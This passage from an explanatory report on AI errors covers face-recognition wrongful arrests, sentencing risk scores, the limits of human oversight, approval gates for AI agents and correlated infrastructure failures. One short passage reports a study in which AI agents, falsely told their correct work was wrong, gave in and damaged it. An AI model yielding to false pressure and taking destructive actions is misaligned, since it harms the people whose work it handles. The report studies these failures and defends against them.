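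A photo line-up adds very little evidence that a match is right, because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit. According to the ACLU's lawsuit, as quoted in Reason, police also fill the other places with people who resemble the matched person instead of the culprit. If a witness would pick the real culprit 70% of the time and a close look-alike 60% of the time, then a witness picking the matched person raises the chance that the match is right from 4.8% to 5.5%.

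### The arrests

Two of the best-known wrongful arrests happened in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a poor-quality still from the shop's camera. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. The two most recent cases in the table involve much longer detention.

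| Person | Year of arrest | Time in custody | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | 2020 | About 30 hours | Arrest in front of his children |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | 2023 | About 11 hours | Arrest while heavily pregnant |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | 2024 | One night | Debt for bail; neighbours still ask about the case |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | 2025 | Six months | Home, car and belongings |
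| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina | 2026 | 86 days | Job, house and custody of two children |

According to Reason, the software rated Richardson, the man arrested in the Florida car-theft case, an 85% match, but time cards showed he was at work when the thief was selling the car. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided the matter and says its officers use every available resource.

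Richardson lost custody of his children because of his arrest. In *Santosky* the justices required clear and convincing evidence before a state could take children away permanently. Richardson may get custody back, but the arrest required far less proof, and no judge had to consider the effect on the children first.

Lipps spent the longest in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. Police wanted her for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. Her lawsuit says that she had never been to the state, no witness from the banks identified her, and she did not look like the woman in the footage. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the match came from software made by Clearview AI.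 No court has yet tested Lipps's claims. She is asking for $10 million. Williams received $300,000 from Detroit in 2024.

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States, including Dillon and Richardson, whom police had arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results. That is a small number for seven years, and it would be fair to weigh it against the searches that led to the right person, but nobody has published a total for those searches or for the mistaken arrests.

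The number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known count, because the known victims tend to have unusually good alibis. Dillon's lawyer produced evidence that he was at work, Richardson had time cards, and Lipps lived so far away that driving to the scene and back would have taken three or four days. Someone who lives two streets from the crime and was home alone would find it much harder to prove a mistake. A suspect may also never learn that the investigation began with face recognition, and may plead guilty to get out of jail. About 95% of American convictions come from plea bargains, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, so most convicted defendants never have a jury apply the reasonable doubt standard.

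### "Only a lead"

Police forces reply that a match is only a lead. Tips from neighbours can also be wrong, and police are still allowed to use them. Jacksonville's sheriff has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as the only evidence for an arrest. If officers treat every match as a reason to look further, even software that is wrong 19 times in 20 can be useful, because checking 20 names is much easier than checking 10 million.

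This is a good defence of face recognition as a search tool but a poor defence of the arrests, several of which broke this rule. According to Lipps's complaint, West Fargo and North Dakota state policies forbid officers to rely on a match alone. The police department's policy in Florence, Kentucky, also treats matches only as leads, according to the complaint of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective there arrested in 2024 over a forged cheque.

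In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also held that the detective could not rely at this stage on qualified immunity, which often shields officials from lawsuits. This is an early ruling by one trial judge, so other courts need not follow it.

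The reply also overlooks that the strict test comes after the harm. To arrest someone, American police need only probable cause, which courts describe as a fair probability of guilt and which can be lower than 50%. If the threshold is one in three, for example, the formula gives k = 0.5, meaning that arresting an innocent person is half as bad as leaving a guilty one at large. That may be reasonable for a few hours at a police station, but it is hard to defend for Richardson's 86 days in jail or Lipps's six months.

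None of the five people in the table went to trial, because prosecutors dropped the cases. The criminal standard of proof worked in the sense that none of them was convicted, but it did not keep them out of jail. It applies only at the verdict, so it cannot prevent harm done earlier.

One remedy is to require more certainty as detention gets longer. Police could still arrest on probable cause, but a judge would need stronger evidence, independent of the software, to keep someone in jail beyond a few days or send them to another state. Some guilty people would go free in the meantime, and a few would flee or commit another crime. Longer checks would increase this harm, but in the known cases they would have been quick, and one phone call to Richardson's employer might have been enough.

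Police had plenty of time to investigate Dillon, whom the software identified in December 2023 and officers arrested the following August. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which is unlikely for a man living 300 miles away. The suspect had also picked up food ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably had a name and payment details. According to the lawsuit, police never asked for these details, and a search of licence-plate cameras found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area.

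Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars police from arresting someone solely because of a face recognition match or a line-up that directly follows one. Before police put a matched person in a line-up, they must have independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review earlier cases in which it had used face recognition to get arrest warrants.

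The limit on line-ups matters most. Officers can easily satisfy a rule against relying "solely" on software by showing a witness a line-up, as Richardson's case suggests. The witness's choice then looks like a second piece of evidence, although it adds almost nothing. Requiring independent evidence before a line-up prevents this. But it doesn't make officers search for evidence that would clear the suspect, and an officer who already believes the match may not look very hard.

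### Risk scores at sentencing

The reasonable-doubt standard protects defendants until the verdict, and after that judges have more freedom. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after police linked him to a drive-by shooting and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, which rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described people like him rather than him as an individual.

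In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a score but must have other reasons for the sentence, and that the score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that it relies on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minority offenders fairly.

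A prediction can hardly meet the standard for proving a past crime. Suppose 60 out of 100 people whom the software rates as high-risk go on to offend again. By the formula, keeping all of them in prison longer makes sense only if imprisoning someone who would not have offended is at most 1.5 times as bad as releasing someone who does. In *Addington* the justices accepted that nobody could prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, but they relied on doctors to keep reviewing the patient and release him if he recovered. A prisoner with a fixed sentence usually has fewer chances of review and, like a defendant wrongly refused bail, would struggle to prove that the prediction was mistaken.

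The best argument for the scores is that judges make these predictions anyway, often from a short hearing and their own impressions. A tested score could be more accurate and could also persuade a judge to release someone. The argument is fair, but it depends on independent tests of accuracy, which are difficult when the method is secret. It also supports using scores to shorten sentences more than to lengthen them, because the person who loses the extra years is the one the software may have misjudged.

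The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. The European Union has gone further, and since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as it does for face recognition, because a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always point to some other reason for a long sentence.

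## What human oversight can and cannot prevent

Rules for courts, hospitals and government offices often let software advise as long as a person decides. Premise 5 relies on that person, as well as on testing, to keep severe errors rare. Human oversight means a person's power and practical ability to check, correct or stop a system's output before it takes effect. An official who has that power but no time to use it does not provide oversight.

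### Four conditions

A reviewer needs enough time to understand an AI system's output and act on it, information from outside the system to check it against, the skill to judge that information, and the authority to reject the output. Three jobs show how much these conditions can vary.

| | Radiologist reading flagged scans | Grid operator in an emergency | Official signing 300 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
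| Time | Usually minutes | Seconds | 96 seconds each in an eight-hour day |
| Independent information | The scan itself and older scans | Instruments that do not feed the same software | The applicant's file, if there is time to open it |
| Skill | Years of training | Training, but little practice with rare emergencies | Varies |
| Authority | Signs the report | Can usually override the software | Often exists on paper, but refusing takes more work than agreeing |

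The radiologist comes closest to meeting all four, but the software's marks can affect how they read the scan. Sánchez describes a small experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors, so the drop in a real clinic could be smaller. Radiologists can keep their judgement independent by recording an opinion before they see the software's. The safety alert in the German screening programme works this way, appearing only after the radiologist has cleared the scan.

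Suppose a faulty controller disconnects a large power station and the grid will start cutting off customers in ten seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to work out which alarm matters cannot prevent the power cuts. Pilots of the 737 MAX similarly had too little time to make sense of their alarms. On the grid, an automatic relay has to act instead. The operator can still oversee the software earlier, by limiting what it may do or by checking its forecast of tomorrow's demand, which leaves hours to spot a mistake.

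The official's problem is mostly a lack of time. If a file takes ten minutes to read, the official can read 48 of the 300 in an eight-hour day. If 4% of the software's decisions are wrong, there are 12 errors a day, and an official who reads 48 files at random and spots 90% of the errors in them catches fewer than two on average. For the other 252 decisions, the official sees only the software's output. This office would still comply with Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in high-level systems.

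### The errors that get through

A simple model of review takes two links from the chain that leads from a wrong output to a harm:

remaining error = system's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

If a system is wrong 4% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors leaves 0.4% of decisions wrong, and one who catches 40% leaves 2.4%. Real catch rates vary. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of software's incorrect diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat.

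The model assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct output. A fuller version is

total error = e × m + (1 − e) × o

where e is the system's error rate, m the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With e at 4% and m at 10%, the reviewer does more harm than good once o exceeds 3.75%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and citations of CORA, an AI assistant that looks up medical sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

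| 736 answers | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The doctors failed to avoid 61 of CORA's 92 mistakes (m = 66%) and got 67 of the 644 cases wrong where CORA was right (o = 10%). The formula gives a total error of 17.4%, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone. CORA therefore helped the doctors, but they still made more errors with its help than it made alone.

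This count treats all errors as equally bad, so it does not settle whether doctors should be left out of the decision. Their involvement reduced total harm if the 31 mistakes they avoided would have been, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the 67 they introduced. For actions that nobody can undo, a reviewer who can only refuse will often reduce total harm, since a wrong refusal usually causes a delay and a wrong approval causes permanent harm. This is less likely in diagnosis, where rejecting a correct answer can also kill.

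### Can a person and AI beat both alone?

A doctor and an AI system often make different mistakes, so together they could be more accurate than either alone. In Chanda's study, the doctor's first answer, CORA's answer or both were right 94% of the time. The doctors' final answers were right much less often because the doctors could not always tell which answer to believe.

Most language model trials have had the same outcome. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a newer trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

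Breast screening is the most likely exception, where radiologists and AI together may do better than either alone. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. In the German programme, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal. Neither study tested the software alone, so the evidence for this advantage is indirect.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily a doctor can check the output. Rechecking a marked spot on a mammogram takes seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results so far. If it is right, oversight probably works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

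### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in that output. In an experiment that Sánchez reports, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but they don't measure how often radiologists err at work, because no patient's care depended on the answers and software in real use is wrong much less often than the suggestions in the experiment.

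*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm from the bad advice, but it did not prevent it.

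Wrong advice is more persuasive when it appears to have evidence behind it. In some cases, the doctors in Chanda's study started with the right answer and CORA then gave them a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. The groups are small, but the difference is large. A citation seems to give the reviewer independent information, even though the system chose it.

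Time pressure may make mistakes larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times and fixed a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. They abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates seemed further off when they were hurried. Older research gives more reason to worry about busy reviewers. People are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

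One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by specialists who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught a bad assessment.

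### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's skill may also fade when software does part of the work every day. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It compared the colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

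Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers removed it. Among the experienced doctors, the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors.

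The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which account for much of the increase in detection with AI, so doctors could lose the habit of looking for them without affecting the results. The Polish doctors also worked both with and without AI in the same months, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it completely.

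If reviewers' skills fade while using AI, they will miss a growing share of errors, and a test of oversight on the first day will overstate the protection it provides a year later. Hospitals could check for this by having doctors do some of their work without AI and tracking the results.

### Green's objection

Many governments allow an agency to use an algorithm if a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that lawmakers rarely ask whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, he says, the requirement does harm, because a flawed system gets less scrutiny and looks acceptable when an official signs its decisions. It also shifts public blame for the system's failures to that official from the agency that bought the software and the company that sold it.

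The experiments support Green's premise that people often fail at oversight. The official with 300 decisions a day would sign about ten wrong ones, which shows how blame could shift to the overseer. Dinerstein makes a similar complaint about medicine in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?*, writing that courts rarely if ever find the software at fault when a person had the job of overseeing it. This is a doctor's opinion rather than a count of cases.

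The main reply is that these failures come from oversight that nobody designed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors had ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice on three. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable three different kinds of language model judged the advice to be. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them information from outside the system, but the three models could share a mistake and show green for bad advice. Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to spot than errors that models make naturally.

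Agencies and hospitals can also measure how many errors their reviewers catch by mixing in outputs they know to be wrong, then withdrawing these cases before they affect anyone. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 83% and 94%. MASAI used a better method, testing the software and the radiologists together on the outcome that mattered.

This answers Green where somebody runs such tests, but not where the law requires only that a person be in the process. Green calls it vital to ensure that oversight provides the protection it promises, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. An agency that does not know what share of errors its reviewers miss has no basis for claiming that their presence makes a risky system safe, and it should probably bear the blame for the errors they miss.

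### Two people to confirm a face

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features). Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. It will apply from December 2027, along with the other duties for listed high-risk uses.

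The benefit of a second check depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them catches 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so together they catch 64%. But suppose half the false matches are such close look-alikes that nobody can spot them from the pictures, and each person independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only 48%, or eight more false matches in every 100 than one person alone.

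The rule requires the two people to verify a match separately, which matters because people defer to colleagues as well as machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. But both people still compare the same two photographs, so neither supplies the independent evidence that Detroit's police now need before a line-up.

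Article 14(5) also lets EU or national law waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

### When nobody can undo the action

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that, in their model of AI agents, no amount of review and no ability to undo actions can replace preventing an irreversible one. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they call the paper preliminary.

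In one example, a company's AI agent handles customer sessions. As safeguards, the company can review the agent's actions, make them easier to reverse, and make some of them impossible. In a small share of sessions, the agent makes a transfer of at least $50,000 that nobody can reverse. The company requires its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, to stay below $2,500.

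Under the worst attack the company considers, a catastrophic transfer occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. These sessions make up at least 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least

(0.59% ÷ 1%) × $50,000 ≈ $30,000

This is about 12 times the limit. More review and better recovery reduce other losses but not this one, so the company can meet its limit only by making nearly all such transfers impossible.

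The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot stop a catastrophic transfer, and once that is granted, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The other, milder assumptions are that losses add up, that review and recovery reduce ordinary losses with diminishing returns, and that the company judges itself against a fixed list of possible attacks. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens in proportion if review can stop some catastrophic actions. They also say that all their figures are illustrative.

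Human review before an action can often stop it, but reviewers may have to catch nearly every catastrophic error to keep losses small. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where transfers are usually larger than the minimum, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is about $148,000. Reviewers would have to stop just over 98% of the catastrophic transfers to bring that below $2,500 without any prevention. In the experiments on wrong advice, people fell far short of that rate.

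In another version of the model, review does block catastrophic actions, and reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine. But they can't examine everything, so a catastrophe still gets through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. A company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes.

### Approval steps for AI agents

An alarm, log or backup that works only after a permanent action does not help the person harmed by that action. An approval step helps because the action waits for a person's answer, but it stops only the errors that person catches. It also helps only if silence counts as a refusal. If the software goes ahead when nobody replies within five minutes, an action submitted while the reviewer is at lunch can happen without review.

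A company can work out how good its reviewers must be by rearranging the simple model:

share of errors the reviewer may miss = tolerable error rate ÷ agent's error rate

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the wrong customer's records once in 1,000 deletions, and the company will tolerate one wrong deletion in 100,000. Its reviewers can then miss at most 1% of the mistakes. If they miss 10% of the errors planted to test them, the company must make the agent ten times more accurate or take away its ability to delete records permanently.

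An agent can still be useful without the ability to take irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee suggest handling these actions through a separate process that excludes the agent and needs its own authorisation. For example, an agent could draft a payment to a new supplier, while an employee phones the supplier to confirm the account number and sends the money from another system. The call gives the employee information that the agent did not supply.

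Human oversight becomes less effective when people are asked to approve too many actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, in which users who face constant prompts click "approve" by reflex. It recommends blocking the most dangerous actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person only about the rest. An agent that takes 500 actions a day and has to ask about one in five would interrupt its user 100 times a day.

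The sorting also has to be right. Waghmare and Sufi, whose gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone, compared the labels supplied with software tools with the draft ratings in their own registry, and the two disagreed for 118 of 481 tools. Their ratings are not a proven standard either, but a gate that relies on wrong labels will let some permanent actions through without human approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand, which is a good guide to where reviewers should spend their time.

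Blocking an AI agent's actions can limit harm even when its judgement has failed. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused AI agents of mistakes in correct work, and the agents often damaged the work while trying to fix it. A gate that intercepted destructive actions cut these needless corrections by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the false accusation. Requiring agents to find new evidence before undoing finished work made them better at rejecting the accusation, but the gates did more to limit the damage.

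## Errors that spread through infrastructure and shared systems

Correlated errors occur together because many users depend on the same system. Reviewers and approval steps stop mistakes one at a time, so they don't help much when a single fault causes the same mistake in many places at once.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious software fault each year. If every hospital has its own system, an average of one hospital a year has a fault, and more than five have one in the same year only about once in 1,700 years. If they all share one system, a fault occurs only about once in 1,000 years, but it hits all 1,000 hospitals at the same time.

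In both cases, computers fail at an average of one hospital a year. But a hospital whose computers fail can send its patients to a neighbouring hospital only if that hospital's computers still work. Suppose neighbouring hospitals and repair crews can handle five failures at a time.

| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals hit per year, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Years with no fault anywhere | 37% | 99.9% |
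| Hospitals left without help per year, on average | 0.0007 | 0.995 |

Sharing the system leaves over 1,000 times as many hospitals without help, although each hospital's own risk of a fault has not changed. Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between, with separate systems that share a few parts. If n hospitals each have a yearly fault probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the faults of any two of them, the standard deviation of the number hit in a year is

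√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

This is 1 hospital when ρ is 0, 7 when ρ is 0.05 and about 32 when ρ is 1. With many users, even a weak dependence on a shared part makes the bad years much worse.

Shared errors can also take away a person's alternatives. If five insurers each wrongly refuse one applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will wrongly refuse the same applicant one time in 100,000. If they use the same software and so make the same mistakes, this happens one time in ten. A wrongful refusal is then much harder to repair, because applying to the other insurers doesn't help.

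Researchers call this reliance on the same models algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Buying from different vendors may not be enough to avoid this. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same individuals. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks), and depended on how developers had adapted it. However, many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so users could often diversify without losing accuracy.

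In medicine this is still mostly a prediction. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose that health systems watch for failures of one vendor's model across many institutions, but they call this the least mature of their five concerns. (Both have ties to companies in the field.)

### How a blackout spreads

The users of a power grid are physically connected, so a fault in one place can cause others. When a power line disconnects, its load shifts at once to the lines that remain. Suppose five lines feed a city and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the city uses 375 MW, the loss of one line leaves 94 MW on each of the other four, and the lights stay on. If the city uses 425 MW, each remaining line has to carry 106 MW, relays disconnect the overloaded lines to protect them, and the city goes dark. In general, n equal lines of capacity C survive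 the loss of one only if

total load ≤ (n − 1) × C

Operators try to keep the grid within this limit. After a line fails, they have to restore the margin before another fails, because with a total load of 375 MW, a second failure would put 125 MW on each of the three remaining lines. They can restore the margin only if they know that the first line has failed.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled shortly after 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The software did not use AI. The control room operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped. At 14:41 the server running the software failed and passed its work to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it transferred, so the backup failed too, 13 minutes later.

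The computer staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server at 15:08. They believed they had solved the problem but did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

At 15:05 FirstEnergy lost its first major line, Harding-Chamberlin, followed by Hanna-Juniper and Star-South Canton. All three had short-circuited on trees that the company had failed to trim, according to EEPower's *DOE report says blackout was FirstEnergy's fault*. Other grid organisations phoned to ask about the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own outdated information and discounted the calls. Smaller lines in northern Ohio began to fail from 15:39. Just before 16:06 the Sammis-Star line disconnected, which closed the main path for power from eastern to northern Ohio. By 16:12 the regional grid had split into separate islands.

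Nearly two hours passed between the failure of the alarms and the loss of Sammis-Star, and the rest of the collapse took about six minutes. The operators lacked the information to act during those two hours, and the later failures came too fast for them to respond. The relays worsened the failure for the grid as a whole, because disconnecting a line to protect it from damage shifts its load onto other lines.

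*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organisations. That is a fair account of responsibility, since somebody chose not to trim the trees, but the alarm failure still mattered because it hid the problem during the only hour when operators could have dealt with it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the grid's reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

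### Restored power and lost lives

The 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Power eventually returned everywhere, but some parts of the United States waited four days for it. Estimates of the American cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion.

Some people did not survive the outage. Researchers estimate such deaths by comparing the number of deaths with the number normally expected. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, cites a study that found about 90 excess deaths in New York City, a rise of 28%. The likely reasons include frail people having to climb stairs when lifts stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. The outage also stopped refrigerators and the pumps that bring drinking water to buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable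 New York City Residents*.

A blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over that day and the next two, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300, and no clear rise in Portugal. They found no evidence of an excess over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths, but with an interval from −35 to 330, so chance could explain the result. The blackout probably killed many more people than officials counted, but the exact number is unknown and most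 of the victims can't be identified.

A service may be restored after a ten-hour outage while some of the people who lost it never recover, so regulators should consider the effects on people as well as the service when judging whether the harm is reversible. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption itself is irreversible, although it covers deaths separately.

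### AI in control rooms

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of an operational technology system. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published this guidance in December 2025 with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

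| Level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Controllers on the equipment | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| Control room for one process | Models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
| Whole site | Predicting when machines need maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
| Business offices | Language models and agents that analyse data and organise work |

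Some manufacturers also build in models that predict changes in grid frequency. Water companies and railways can use similar models to forecast demand or flag worn parts, though the signals that keep trains apart mostly follow fixed rules. In all three sectors, AI seems mostly to advise people or handle narrow tasks, and rarely to run the network.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI fault in the control of a power grid, water system or railway causing a death. Some people blamed AI for several large outages in November 2026, but the evidence for a direct role is weak. The worst was on 13 November, when the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures from every American airport for nearly five hours. A contractor installing a router at a remote site in Arkansas had flooded the agency's network with connection attempts. This disrupted 17 of its 22 regional control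 centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. About 3,500 planes in the air landed safely, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause* (Iseminger, 2026) reports that the head of the FAA said investigators had found no sign that AI was involved.

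The US Homeland Security Secretary nevertheless said that AI had probably caused the month's outages, though he relied on one unnamed person in the technology industry and also called the outages unrelated, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). A less direct link is more plausible. AI tools help people find software flaws much faster, companies rush to patch them, and some patches break things. Experts quoted in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought this a likely factor, though the causes were still unclear, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also links some system failures to such patches. The increase in outages may have been smaller than it looked, since a CISA official found that week's outages up only "a little bit" compared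 with the previous 52 weeks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

Attackers can deliberately cause correlated failures, since a flaw in widely used software exposes every utility that runs it. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI is speeding up attacks on water systems and power plants.

### What the guidance asks of operators

The agencies advise operators to check whether an established tool would do before they use AI. They also say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it can produce false information.

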